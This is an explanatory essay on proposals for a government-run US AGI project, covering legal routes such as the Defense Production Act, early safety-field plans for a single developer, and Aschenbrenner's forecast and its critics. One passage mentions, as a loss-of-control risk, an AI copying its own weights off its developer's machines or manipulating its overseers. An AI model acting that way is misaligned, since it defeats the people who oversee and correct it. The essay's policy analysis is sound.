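# A US National AGI Project as a Concentration of Power: The Safety Field's Critiques

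## What a national AGI project would be

A national AGI project is a proposed United States effort, directed by the federal government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The companies doing the work could remain privately owned. Competing private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now build the most capable systems. The idea drew wide attention in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast a government project in a series of essays and a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

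Many who take AGI seriously see it as a stage on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. They expect the gap to be short, because AI research is cognitive work that AGI could do.

### Why an early lead might grow

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. So a developer whose model could do an AI researcher's job would already own enough chips to run a great many copies day and night to design its successor. The successor would be a better researcher, and copies of it could then design the next model.

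Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI systems take over the research and make it ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has done five years' worth of research at the old pace. In this way, a modest lead in time could become a very large lead in capability, though these figures are only illustrative. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

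There are good reasons to doubt that it would go so smoothly. Research requires experiments as well as ideas, and extra copies of a model do not supply the chips that experiments need. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. And a rival can erase the lead by stealing the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. That is one of the main arguments for involving the government. How much the shortage of chips would slow automated research is still in dispute. The answer matters because, if leads stay small, other companies and countries can still push back against whoever runs the leading project.

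### The model from the 1940s

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army's Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. The project initially aimed to build a bomb before Germany did. At its peak it employed roughly 130,000 people, most of them building and running the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made enriched uranium and plutonium. It cost about $2 billion at the time, and very few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Private firms did much of the work under contract. DuPont, for example, built and ran the government-owned plutonium plant at Hanford. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the Army in 1947.

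One important difference from the Manhattan Project is that there was no atomic bomb industry in 1942, so the government could create one and be its only customer. An AGI project would start with several large companies already in the field, each with its own investors, customers and chips. The government would have to work through them, absorb them or shut them out.

### Degrees of state involvement

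The mildest form is regulation, in which companies decide what to build and the state sets conditions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 was a light version of this, requiring developers to notify the government before training any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a fuller system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need a new statute.

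Under a defence contract, the state is a customer. The military buys access to a model and negotiates the terms of use, and a company that dislikes the terms can normally decline the contract. A large customer still has influence, particularly over a company that depends on it.

In a public-private partnership, the government supplies something the companies lack, such as secure sites, computing power or legal cover for working together. Competitors who pool their work risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, protects them if they act under a voluntary agreement that the attorney general has approved as necessary to national defence. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, President Trump has authorised the exemption twice in his second term, for munitions makers and for nuclear energy.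 The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), a university policy centre, argued that a president could also use the Act to provide computing power through a public cloud, even if Congress declined to fund one.

The state can also become a part-owner of AI companies and their suppliers. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts such stakes among the signs that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That seems to confuse part-ownership with control, since the holder of a 5 per cent stake cannot tell a company what to train. Kalash argues more convincingly that a government that owns part of a company has a motive to be lenient when regulating it or enforcing competition law against it. He would put any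 stake in a separate public fund with capped or suspended voting rights.

The next step, forced consolidation, turns the country's several projects into one. The government merges the companies' frontier work (the training of the most capable models) or makes it impossible for anyone outside a chosen project to do that work. There is a single project when one chain of command decides which models to train and who may use them. If the government owned a tenth of each of five companies, there would still be five managements, any of which could outbid or expose the others. If it instead steered all the advanced chips to one of the five, there would be one project, even with every share in private hands. Ownership could also create a single project in effect, if the state held controlling votes in every company and had the same officials cast them.

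Outright nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or formal control of the companies, goes further legally than consolidation. It may add little to the power of the people in charge, who would already control the work after consolidation. It is also legally difficult. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it, and Congress let the Defense Production Act's own power to requisition property lapse a year later. AI companies would be hard to nationalise in practice too. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at such a company, stresses that these organisations are fragile and that much of what makes them productive is tacit knowledge held by people who can resign.

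These measures can also accumulate. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places the United States on a "soft-nationalization path", short of total nationalisation, with Biden's reporting order as an early step.

### Consolidation through the Defense Production Act

A president might use the Defense Production Act to create a single AGI project without buying or seizing any company. The Act's central powers are in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts he deems necessary to the national defence and to perform them ahead of all their other work. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions he deems necessary for that purpose.

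In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president could create a national AGI project. The president would find the project necessary to national defence and order chip suppliers and cloud companies to serve it first. He would then allocate so much of the country's advanced computing to it that nobody else could train a comparable model. The other AI companies would keep their shareholders, offices and existing products, but could build the next generation of models only by joining the project. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

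Her footnote misapplies a phrase about controlling distribution "in the marketplace", which comes from a subsection on domestic energy supplies, where it is part of a restriction. Her argument has to rest on the general allocation power, which is worded broadly enough to support it. Baker (2021), a former military appeals judge, calls the language "broad, if not breathtaking" in *A DPA for the 21st Century* and thinks it could reach cloud services and computing capacity in a crisis.

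Baker found that the executive branch appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from earmarking aircraft for a reserve fleet. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, also counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but he too regards the power as largely untested. By contrast, the Defense Department alone places more than 300,000 priority orders a year. The government's right to have its orders filled first is therefore secure, but it is uncertain whether a court would let it take a supplier's entire capacity.

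The text also bars the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship to civilians. This finding is easier to make than it looks, and Presidents Trump and Biden made it for ventilators and masks, for meat and poultry, and for the ingredients of infant formula. The limit also covers only "material", while the allocation power has extended to services since a 1991 amendment, so government lawyers could argue that rented computing time falls outside the limit.

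It is less clear whether the government can make a company accept a new kind of work. Baker thinks the statute can be read either way and that Congress should state such a duty clearly if it wants one. By default, Commerce Department rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein also points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. But he concedes that Congress plainly meant the statute to authorise some compulsion. A project that only took over existing computing capacity would be on firmer legal ground than one that ordered a company to build something new.

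The Defense Production Act has two further limits that get less attention. First, its power to require companies to perform contracts excludes contracts of employment, so a president could deprive a rival company of chips but could not use the Act to order its researchers to work for him. Second, Baker points out that the Act does not oblige companies to accept less than fair market value, and the law caps the unspent balance that the Act's own fund may carry at $750 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A project that meant to take over most of the country's advanced chips would have to pay for them, and would eventually need money from Congress to do so.

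Congress must also keep renewing most of the Act. The authority lapsed in October and November 2025, and a stopgap funding bill extends it only to December 11, 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House bill approved 41 to 0 in committee in April 2026 would allow the priority powers only in a declared emergency, though the president could meet that condition by declaring a national emergency himself.

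An attempt to monopolise computing power under the present Act would probably end up in court, with an uncertain outcome. Even so, companies that defy an order risk criminal penalties, and Baker observes that the government can sometimes get what it wants through consultation simply because it has a power it could use. The defense secretary threatened to use the Act in a dispute with Anthropic in February 2026.

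### Three different fears

Objections to a national AGI project come from at least three fears, which people often conflate. One is loss of control, in which the AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a model that copies its own weights off the developer's machines or manipulates its overseers. Another is war between states, in which a rival government sees an American project nearing a decisive advantage and resorts to sabotage or attack while it still can.

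The critiques that began to appear in late 2024 are based on the fear that a few people could use AI to gain control of the state. A president or a handful of officials could use it to put themselves beyond the reach of Congress, the courts and the voters. This could happen even if the AI did what its operators told it to do and no foreign power was involved.

It helps to consider these risks separately because a remedy for one can make another worse. An AI that reliably follows orders would remove much of the worry about losing control, but it would also let someone seize power without the soldiers, police and clerks who were needed in the past and might refuse. Secrecy that protects the weights from foreign spies also hides the project from people at home who might object to it. Merging the companies might let a single project slow down for safety without a domestic rival overtaking it,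 but it would also remove the rivals that could otherwise hold its leaders in check.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes mostly about loss of control, includes "internal power grabs" among the emergencies for which a project should prepare. She assigns this planning to a geopolitics division within the project, which would also plan for stolen weights and foreign military threats. The planners may therefore work for the officials they would have to stop.

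## Early support in the safety field for a single AGI project

In 2023 and 2024, several people who feared losing control of AI proposed cutting the number of AGI developers, in some cases to one. They wanted governments to end the competition between private companies, which they thought was making a disaster more likely. Most of them wanted an international body rather than an American one. They disagreed about whether the new body should go on to build more powerful systems or wait until its researchers knew how to make them safe.

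### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most explicit case for a single developer in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Under their plan, an international treaty would set up one highly secure laboratory and ban advanced AI development everywhere else.

Member governments would enforce the ban on everyone else by controlling computing power. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas or data, and cloud companies already track the size of the training runs they host. Governments would order these companies to block any run above a set size. The proposed limit was 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order of the same month. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to countries that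 stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules.

A cap of this kind weakens as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the proposal included lowering the cap over time. That would keep the ban effective but also bring smaller and smaller developers under it.

The laboratory was supposed to start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs whose limits its researchers could prove. It would move on to more capable models only after safely matching existing abilities. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first results were expected to be scientific, like those of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

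In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed that the consortium also regulate developers working just below the cap, or certify someone else to do so, and maintain a "kill switch" that would let world leaders halt a training run or withdraw a model in an emergency. He wrote the paper for Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. A draft treaty from the same month, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set out a training cap in formal articles, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

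### The Island and *A Narrow Path*

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies including Anthropic, had sketched a similar arrangement in an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, which Today in the Markets reprinted as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. In what he called a thought experiment, experts trying to build "God-like" AI would work on "The Island", a secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell a system outside the Island until it was provably safe. He also urged the leading companies to coordinate more closely or even merge, and supported turning them into something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

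CERN is a good precedent for governments paying jointly for expensive research. It is a weaker one for the rest of Hogarth's idea, because no law stops anyone else from building a collider and CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2024) proposed that governments first ban anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would also create international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing. Work towards transformative AI under human control would come in the last phase. The plan also includes a central body called GUARD, and one early reader thought the core idea was a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors and more concern for international stability. But someone could easily support the plan for its 20-year ban and have little interest in GUARD.

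### Hammond's American project

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, wanted the United States to start on its own and move quickly. He explained his plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a week after proposing it in Politico. The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. Officials would sort AI research by risk. Companies could freely build products on existing models, but would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. They could do the riskiest training runs only in secure, government-owned data centres.

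This comes close to a single project because officials would control the only buildings where anyone could train the most powerful models. The companies would survive, though, and could still do some high-risk work of their own.

Hammond wanted the government to build capabilities, despite the word "safety" in his title. It would spend billions of dollars training models far more powerful than any company could profitably build, including some it had reason to think were dangerous, so that researchers could study them years before they reached the market. He compared the Manhattan Project's cost of $24 billion in today's money with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4. He accepted that the project might produce a superintelligence, and said he would rather find out under controlled conditions. He contrasted his plan with calls to pause, arguing that the original Manhattan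 Project had tried to master atomic weapons, not slow them down.

Others used the Manhattan Project analogy for a pure research programme. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), published three days after Hammond's post, proposed gathering the best researchers to work out how to make AI safe before anyone built AGI. After the congressional commission's call in late 2024, an op-ed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal agreed that the country needed a Manhattan Project, and wanted it both to prioritise alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and to preserve American technological supremacy. The op-ed could be read as support for either a national AGI project or a safety research programme.

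### Why one developer might be safer

Companies in a race have reason to neglect safety. Hogarth reported that in 2021 only about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's worked on alignment. Hausenloy and colleagues added that safety precautions put a company at a disadvantage, because a model with internet access and more computing power is more useful and sells better than a restricted one. A developer with no rivals could take such precautions without falling behind.

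This argument requires that the project have no serious rival anywhere. Merging American companies would leave Chinese developers in the race and might make them speed up, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warned. A consortium that included China would avoid this problem, and Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that the United States and China might jointly launch the one they proposed.

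One site should also be easier to protect than several. Scientists at MAGIC would work in separate compartments, submit to monitoring of their private lives and sign non-disclosure agreements on pain of prison. The proposal cited the Manhattan Project's secrecy as evidence that such measures can work. But the project is a poor precedent for stopping a determined state, because its secrecy worked much better against people at home than against the Soviet Union, which got details of the plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs before the first test.

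An international laboratory would also employ people from rival countries, whose governments would have strong reasons to recruit them as spies. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged this conflict between international membership and security, and suggested that many countries could join the ban while only a few carefully chosen scientists did the most advanced research. The racing argument is therefore strongest for a worldwide project and the security argument for a national one, so no plan gets the full benefit of both.

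The remaining argument is that having a single developer lowers the risk that a system escapes control and makes it easier to pause. If five companies work independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of building a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single company. Rival companies also struggle to agree on a pause because each has to trust the others, whereas a single project can pause whenever the people in charge decide to.

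That calculation overstates the case for a single project. Companies that use similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so their risks are not really independent, and a project with five companies' chips might take bigger risks than any one of them would have. The project can also pause only if its managers want to. Forethought noted that a pause at the crucial moment might be politically harder if a government had merged its companies to beat China, and Hammond's project was not meant to pause at all.

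Centralising could also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress. They were open to a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they thought this would make security and control harder.

### Checks on the people in charge

The early proposers worried about concentrated power, but mainly in companies. Hogarth thought it "deeply wrong" that a few private firms could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth "without democratic oversight". Hammond wanted government computing facilities partly as a "hedge against runaway corporate power". Miotti cited a poll in which 82 per cent of respondents did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. They all saw governments as the remedy, and wrote much less about what officials might do with the power that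 companies lost.

Hausenloy and colleagues promised member states a fair share of the benefits but did not explain who would appoint or dismiss the head of the consortium, how members would vote or who could inspect the laboratory. Without such rules, the promise would be hard to enforce. Every member would have given up the right to build comparable systems, so a country denied its share could not develop its own without breaking the treaty and losing access to chips.

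Miotti described MAGIC as a way to achieve democratic oversight, by which he seems to have meant that world leaders and AI experts would decide when development could go ahead. But a global ban would need the consent of leaders who do not answer to voters, above all China's. The kill switch would help if an AI system got out of hand, but not if the leaders who held it were misusing the system. Miotti had criticised the companies' safety policies for letting each company decide what counted as an emergency. His consortium would face the same criticism unless someone outside it could overrule it.

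Hogarth's comparison with CERN implies that several governments would share control of the Island, but he did not explain how. In the post that introduced *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and his co-authors called for a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed with all the dangers that come from that". This addresses the risk that one country will impose its will on the others, but not the risk that a few officials will take over the international body itself.

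Hammond's proposal gave outsiders the largest role. Academics would be able to study the inner workings of large models, and independent alignment groups would help set research priorities or even run the project. But he also wanted to exempt it from the usual regulatory process, because he thought review by other agencies and public comment on draft rules would take too long. Those procedures are slow partly because they let people object. Since the project would belong to an American agency, the president would be at the top of its chain of command.

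An international plan could also turn into a national one. Hausenloy and colleagues thought that the United States and a small group of other countries might first impose moratoria at home, then establish the treaty and the consortium. A government that can forbid every large training run on its territory already has much of what it would need to reserve those runs for itself, and it might be tempted to do so if the treaty talks failed. Later proposals for a central project covered built-in checks more thoroughly.

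### Whether anyone changed their mind

The prominent warnings came after the endorsements but mostly from different people, so they don't show that researchers moved from one position to the other. The Forethought researchers who published their doubts in December 2024 had not written any of these four plans. Nor had Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, or Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In March 2025 these three warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). The same month, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argued against building AGI at all, partly because a handful of companies might absorb much of society's power and then either take over governments or fall under their control.

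Miotti is the one early proposer whose emphasis clearly shifted. His 2023 consortium would have worked carefully towards advanced AI, while the 2024 plan began with a 20-year ban. His organisation's later campaign, which ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* describes, aims to prevent superintelligence and criticises existing plans as secretive and undemocratic. This moves away from building, but the stated reason is the danger of extinction, and opposing superintelligence does not mean rejecting a central project. A copy of *Taking control* dated September 2025 still recommends MAGIC, but it also describes the 2023 summit as a future event, so it is weak evidence of what he thought by then.

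It is harder to say anything about the others. Two months after his essay, Hogarth took charge of the British government's £100 million taskforce on AI safety, according to *AI #17*, an issue of a weekly newsletter. This shows he was willing to work through government, but the taskforce was not trying to build AGI, so his taking the job does not settle what he thought of the Island. Hammond was never a typical member of the safety field. The host of a Center for Humane Technology podcast introduced him as having a different perspective from many of its guests, who came mainly from AI safety. A 2023 paper is not good evidence of what Hausenloy and Dennis think today.

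Someone could consistently support MAGIC in 2023 and oppose an American AGI project two years later. MAGIC would have been a treaty organisation with a mandate to go slowly, and it would have made a separate American project illegal. Some people may still have changed their minds without publishing anything about it.

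## Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project, June 2024

The proposals of 2023 asked governments to take charge of advanced AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US government would do so anyway. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. After he was fired, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and started an investment fund for AGI.

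Within three weeks of the essays' publication, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed ten takeaways for a general audience and treated the series as a summary of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling each other.

### What he predicted

Aschenbrenner (2024) thought it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the government's role, he expected Washington to react late and suddenly. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading American AI companies. He expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and some form of government project to exist by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers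 would move to a secure site, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and superintelligence would follow by 2030.

Aschenbrenner based his forecast of a sudden change on March 2020, when the United States went from complacency about the coronavirus to shutting down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He also expected the government to be clumsy, as it had been at the start of the atomic programme, when the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his early research.

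Aschenbrenner thought the state could direct the work without owning the companies, though he did not rule out full nationalisation. One model he gave was the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud providers, AI companies and the government might form a joint venture, and the AI companies would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). He compared the merger to the safety commitments that companies had made to the White House in 2023. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, overstated this by describing it as a call for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

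The comparison with defence contractors is also misleading. Boeing and Lockheed Martin sell to the government as separate firms and often bid against each other, and the 2023 commitments likewise left the AI companies as competitors. Aschenbrenner was predicting something much closer to forced consolidation.

He expected the companies to return to civilian business once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing had done when it used technology from its work on military bombers in the 707 airliner. But military uses of superintelligence would stay with the government, and he did not say who would decide that the dangerous period was over.

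### Would anyone invest in something the state will take?

In *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, Anton Leicht pointed out a problem with assuming, as Aschenbrenner did, that private companies would spend ever larger sums on the way to AGI and that the government would take control just as they succeeded. Investors who expected the government to take control would have less reason to fund these companies, which would become targets for foreign spies and saboteurs and could expect little say and few profits at the end.

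Suppose a company can spend $100 billion for an even chance of building an AGI business worth $400 billion. The expected value is $200 billion, so the investment looks worthwhile. If investors think there is a three-in-four chance that the government will take the business and pay nothing, the expected value falls to $50 billion, less than the company would spend. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on compensation. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Aschenbrenner's joint venture would presumably pay its members, as defence contracts do.

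Investors do not seem to have been put off so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a review of the essays' main predictions as of mid-2026, found that investment had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. Investors may not expect a takeover, or may expect to earn enough before one happens. The effect Leicht describes could still appear if a takeover began to look likely.

Leicht also thought the companies might hide their progress to prevent a government takeover. They could under-report what a model can do, or save up computing power and skip a generation so that nobody saw a gradual advance. This is a problem for any forecast in which officials act because they see AGI coming. Hiding progress would also weaken safety measures that depend on testing each model before the next one arrives.

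Leicht's other objection was about timing. Aschenbrenner thought AI might go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year. The government would therefore have to become alarmed early enough to set up a large project before that year begins, but late enough that the danger is no longer in doubt. Leicht considered this window implausibly narrow. That is a good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's dates, but a weaker reason to doubt that the government will step in at all. A model that can help someone build a weapon might alarm officials well before AGI. Aschenbrenner also allowed that the government might not recognize the danger until the middle of the transition, which he thought would be far more chaotic.

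The dates also depend on how soon AGI arrives. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

### Forecast or self-fulfilling prophecy

Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". He predicted that the government would take over, the companies would merge and Congress would pay. But he also argued for the project, calling it the only sane option. He wanted it to start a couple of years before AI began automating AI research, to leave time to improve security and build a working organisation. He wanted the United States to bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America would not use superintelligence offensively against them,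 in return for giving up their own projects.

Aschenbrenner's prediction could be right and his advice wrong if the government took over AGI development and did it badly, or the reverse could happen if Congress refused to fund a project that would have made everyone safer. He accepted the first possibility and called competence perhaps the most important open question. But describing the project as inevitable also affects the advice, because readers who believe this will try to improve the project instead of preventing it. Forethought later disputed that the project was inevitable.

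Gideon Futerman, posting as Deogin (2024), argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the forecast would help bring about what it described. He drew on securitisation theory, an international relations theory that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts this. Governments can then take measures that normal politics would not allow. In Futerman's example, air pollution from a coal plant near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but it might well respond with bombing to a missile that killed only five people.

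Futerman relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that such attempts tended to fail when governments came to see the danger as a contest between nations. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". He thought that once governments saw AGI as necessary for national survival, they would race even without a serious competitor, as the Manhattan Project had continued after the German bomb programme failed. He also thought they would find it hard to use a lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hoped, because the fear that had produced the lead would remain.

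His argument is strongest against the claim that a project is "inevitable". If a project depends on officials accepting a particular view of AGI, people can argue them out of that view. But the argument doesn't show that the forecast is false, since a self-fulfilling prediction can still be correct. There is also little evidence that these essays in particular influenced the government. Futerman noted that an article in The Economist about situational awareness did not mention Aschenbrenner.

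### Superintelligence as a decisive weapon

Aschenbrenner's case for the project begins with the claim that superintelligence will decide wars. He thought it could make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of months might be enough to win a conflict. His examples included superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them. If he is right, no government could leave this technology to private firms.

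According to *Situational Awareness*, the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. The abstract of *Against Racing to AGI* calls that assumption questionable, and it is difficult to test before superintelligence exists. The leading country would still have to turn its AI research into factories, weapons and trained forces, and rivals could respond in the meantime.

Futerman accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, but concluded that this would give China and Russia a reason to attack before the United States finished building it. A project costing trillions of dollars would be hard to hide from them. He thought this danger should make an agreement more attractive to all sides, especially since nobody has superintelligence yet. By contrast, American negotiators in the 1940s were asking the Soviet Union to forgo a bomb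 that the United States already had.

Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was fanciful because any country could break out of it quickly, and the others would know that falling a few months behind might be permanent. He again assumed that a short lead could give a country decisive power. If such a lead is worth less than he thought, a country gains less by cheating and a treaty is easier to keep.

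Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected to the idea that anyone could use superintelligence as a weapon. MIRI was campaigning for governments to install an "off-switch" for frontier AI. Bensinger agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence was probably 5 to 15 years away and that the companies did not take the danger seriously enough. But he expected that any country that built it with current methods would lose control of it and that everyone would die. Bensinger (2024), *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, compared the project's task to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. A large bureaucracy would have months or weeks to solve scientific problems that nobody yet understands, in a field that has made slow progress. Even if it did everything right, superintelligence might need less computing power than expected, in which case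 the government could not keep it to itself.

Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI. As a first step, governments would confine frontier development to a limited number of monitored computing sites, which would make it possible to shut down later. He argued that a ban would require less of governments than Aschenbrenner's project, because governments ban things all the time. One reader replied that a ban would push researchers towards methods that need fewer chips and might work about as well as the war on drugs. Bensinger conceded that a pause would not be permanent, but thought a well-designed one could last for decades.

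The disagreement largely depends on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent could reasonably care more about which country builds it first, but at 90 per cent that hardly matters. We can't infer from either estimate whether an American government that did keep control of superintelligence would use it lawfully.

### Stolen model weights

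Aschenbrenner thought the need to protect model weights was almost enough by itself to justify a government project. If Chinese spies could copy the weights, the United States would in effect be building superintelligence for China. He doubted that American companies were on course to keep out even North Korea. Proper security would require severe vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, who would work in facilities built for classified material and have less freedom to leave. The state would also have to guard the data centres.

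The RAND Corporation had published a study of the same problem shortly before the essays came out. It described 38 ways to steal model weights and five levels of security, the highest of which was meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND doubted that companies could reach that level alone. The study is good evidence that the companies needed help in early 2024, but it doesn't show how secure they are today.

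The government could help the companies with security without merging them. Its agencies already vet the staff of separate defence contractors and inspect their secure sites. They could do the same for three AI companies, though they would have three organisations to protect instead of one. Intelligence officers inside the companies would gain some influence over them but would not decide which models to train. Aschenbrenner's security argument therefore supports close cooperation much better than it supports a single project.

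Events have also weakened the link between protecting the weights and keeping a lead. The mid-2026 *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marked as clearly wrong his prediction that freely downloadable models would fall behind and leave American companies with a durable advantage. It put the leading Chinese models three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. At *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a discussion hosted by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, a speaker from one of the AI companies estimated the American lead at six to nine months. The speaker thought it could be about 18 months without distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

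People can distill a model by using the product, without stealing its weights. A project could prevent this by keeping its best model from the public, but then a small group of officials would have exclusive access to the most capable AI in the country.

The scorecard's verdict is open to argument. Aschenbrenner predicted in a footnote that open models would continue to exist a couple of years behind the frontier, and a commenter on the scorecard replied that the gap was still big enough to keep governments racing. If a lead of six months is decisive, protecting it matters a great deal. A commenter on another evaluation of the forecasts, Harris (2026), *How did Leo do*, says there is no public evidence that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. This proves little, because successful spies try to leave no evidence.

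### Company chiefs and presidents

The rest of the argument is about who should hold this power. Aschenbrenner thought that if private companies built superintelligence, an individual chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government. He added in a footnote that the executive would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. He also argued that unvetted employees might go rogue unnoticed, and that competition could push companies to rush through the most dangerous stage. He wrote that the companies' special governance arrangements had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was probably referring to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 but saw him reinstated within five days.

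Aschenbrenner called his case for the state Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer who preferred long-tested institutions to new designs. He argued that American courts, laws and military norms had long kept government power in check. The armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, he argued, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear weapons. Dubach quotes him as saying that American checks and balances had survived more than 200 years and several technological revolutions.

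Aschenbrenner recognised that a government might abuse superintelligence. Earlier in the series, he wrote that whoever held it would be tempted to crush dissent, and hoped that the country could rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the Constitution. In the chapter on the project, he wanted to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice-president had not known about, and suggested that the Senate should confirm key officials. He also thought allied governments would provide a check. These are weak safeguards for what he considered the most powerful weapon ever built, and he admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks would operate.

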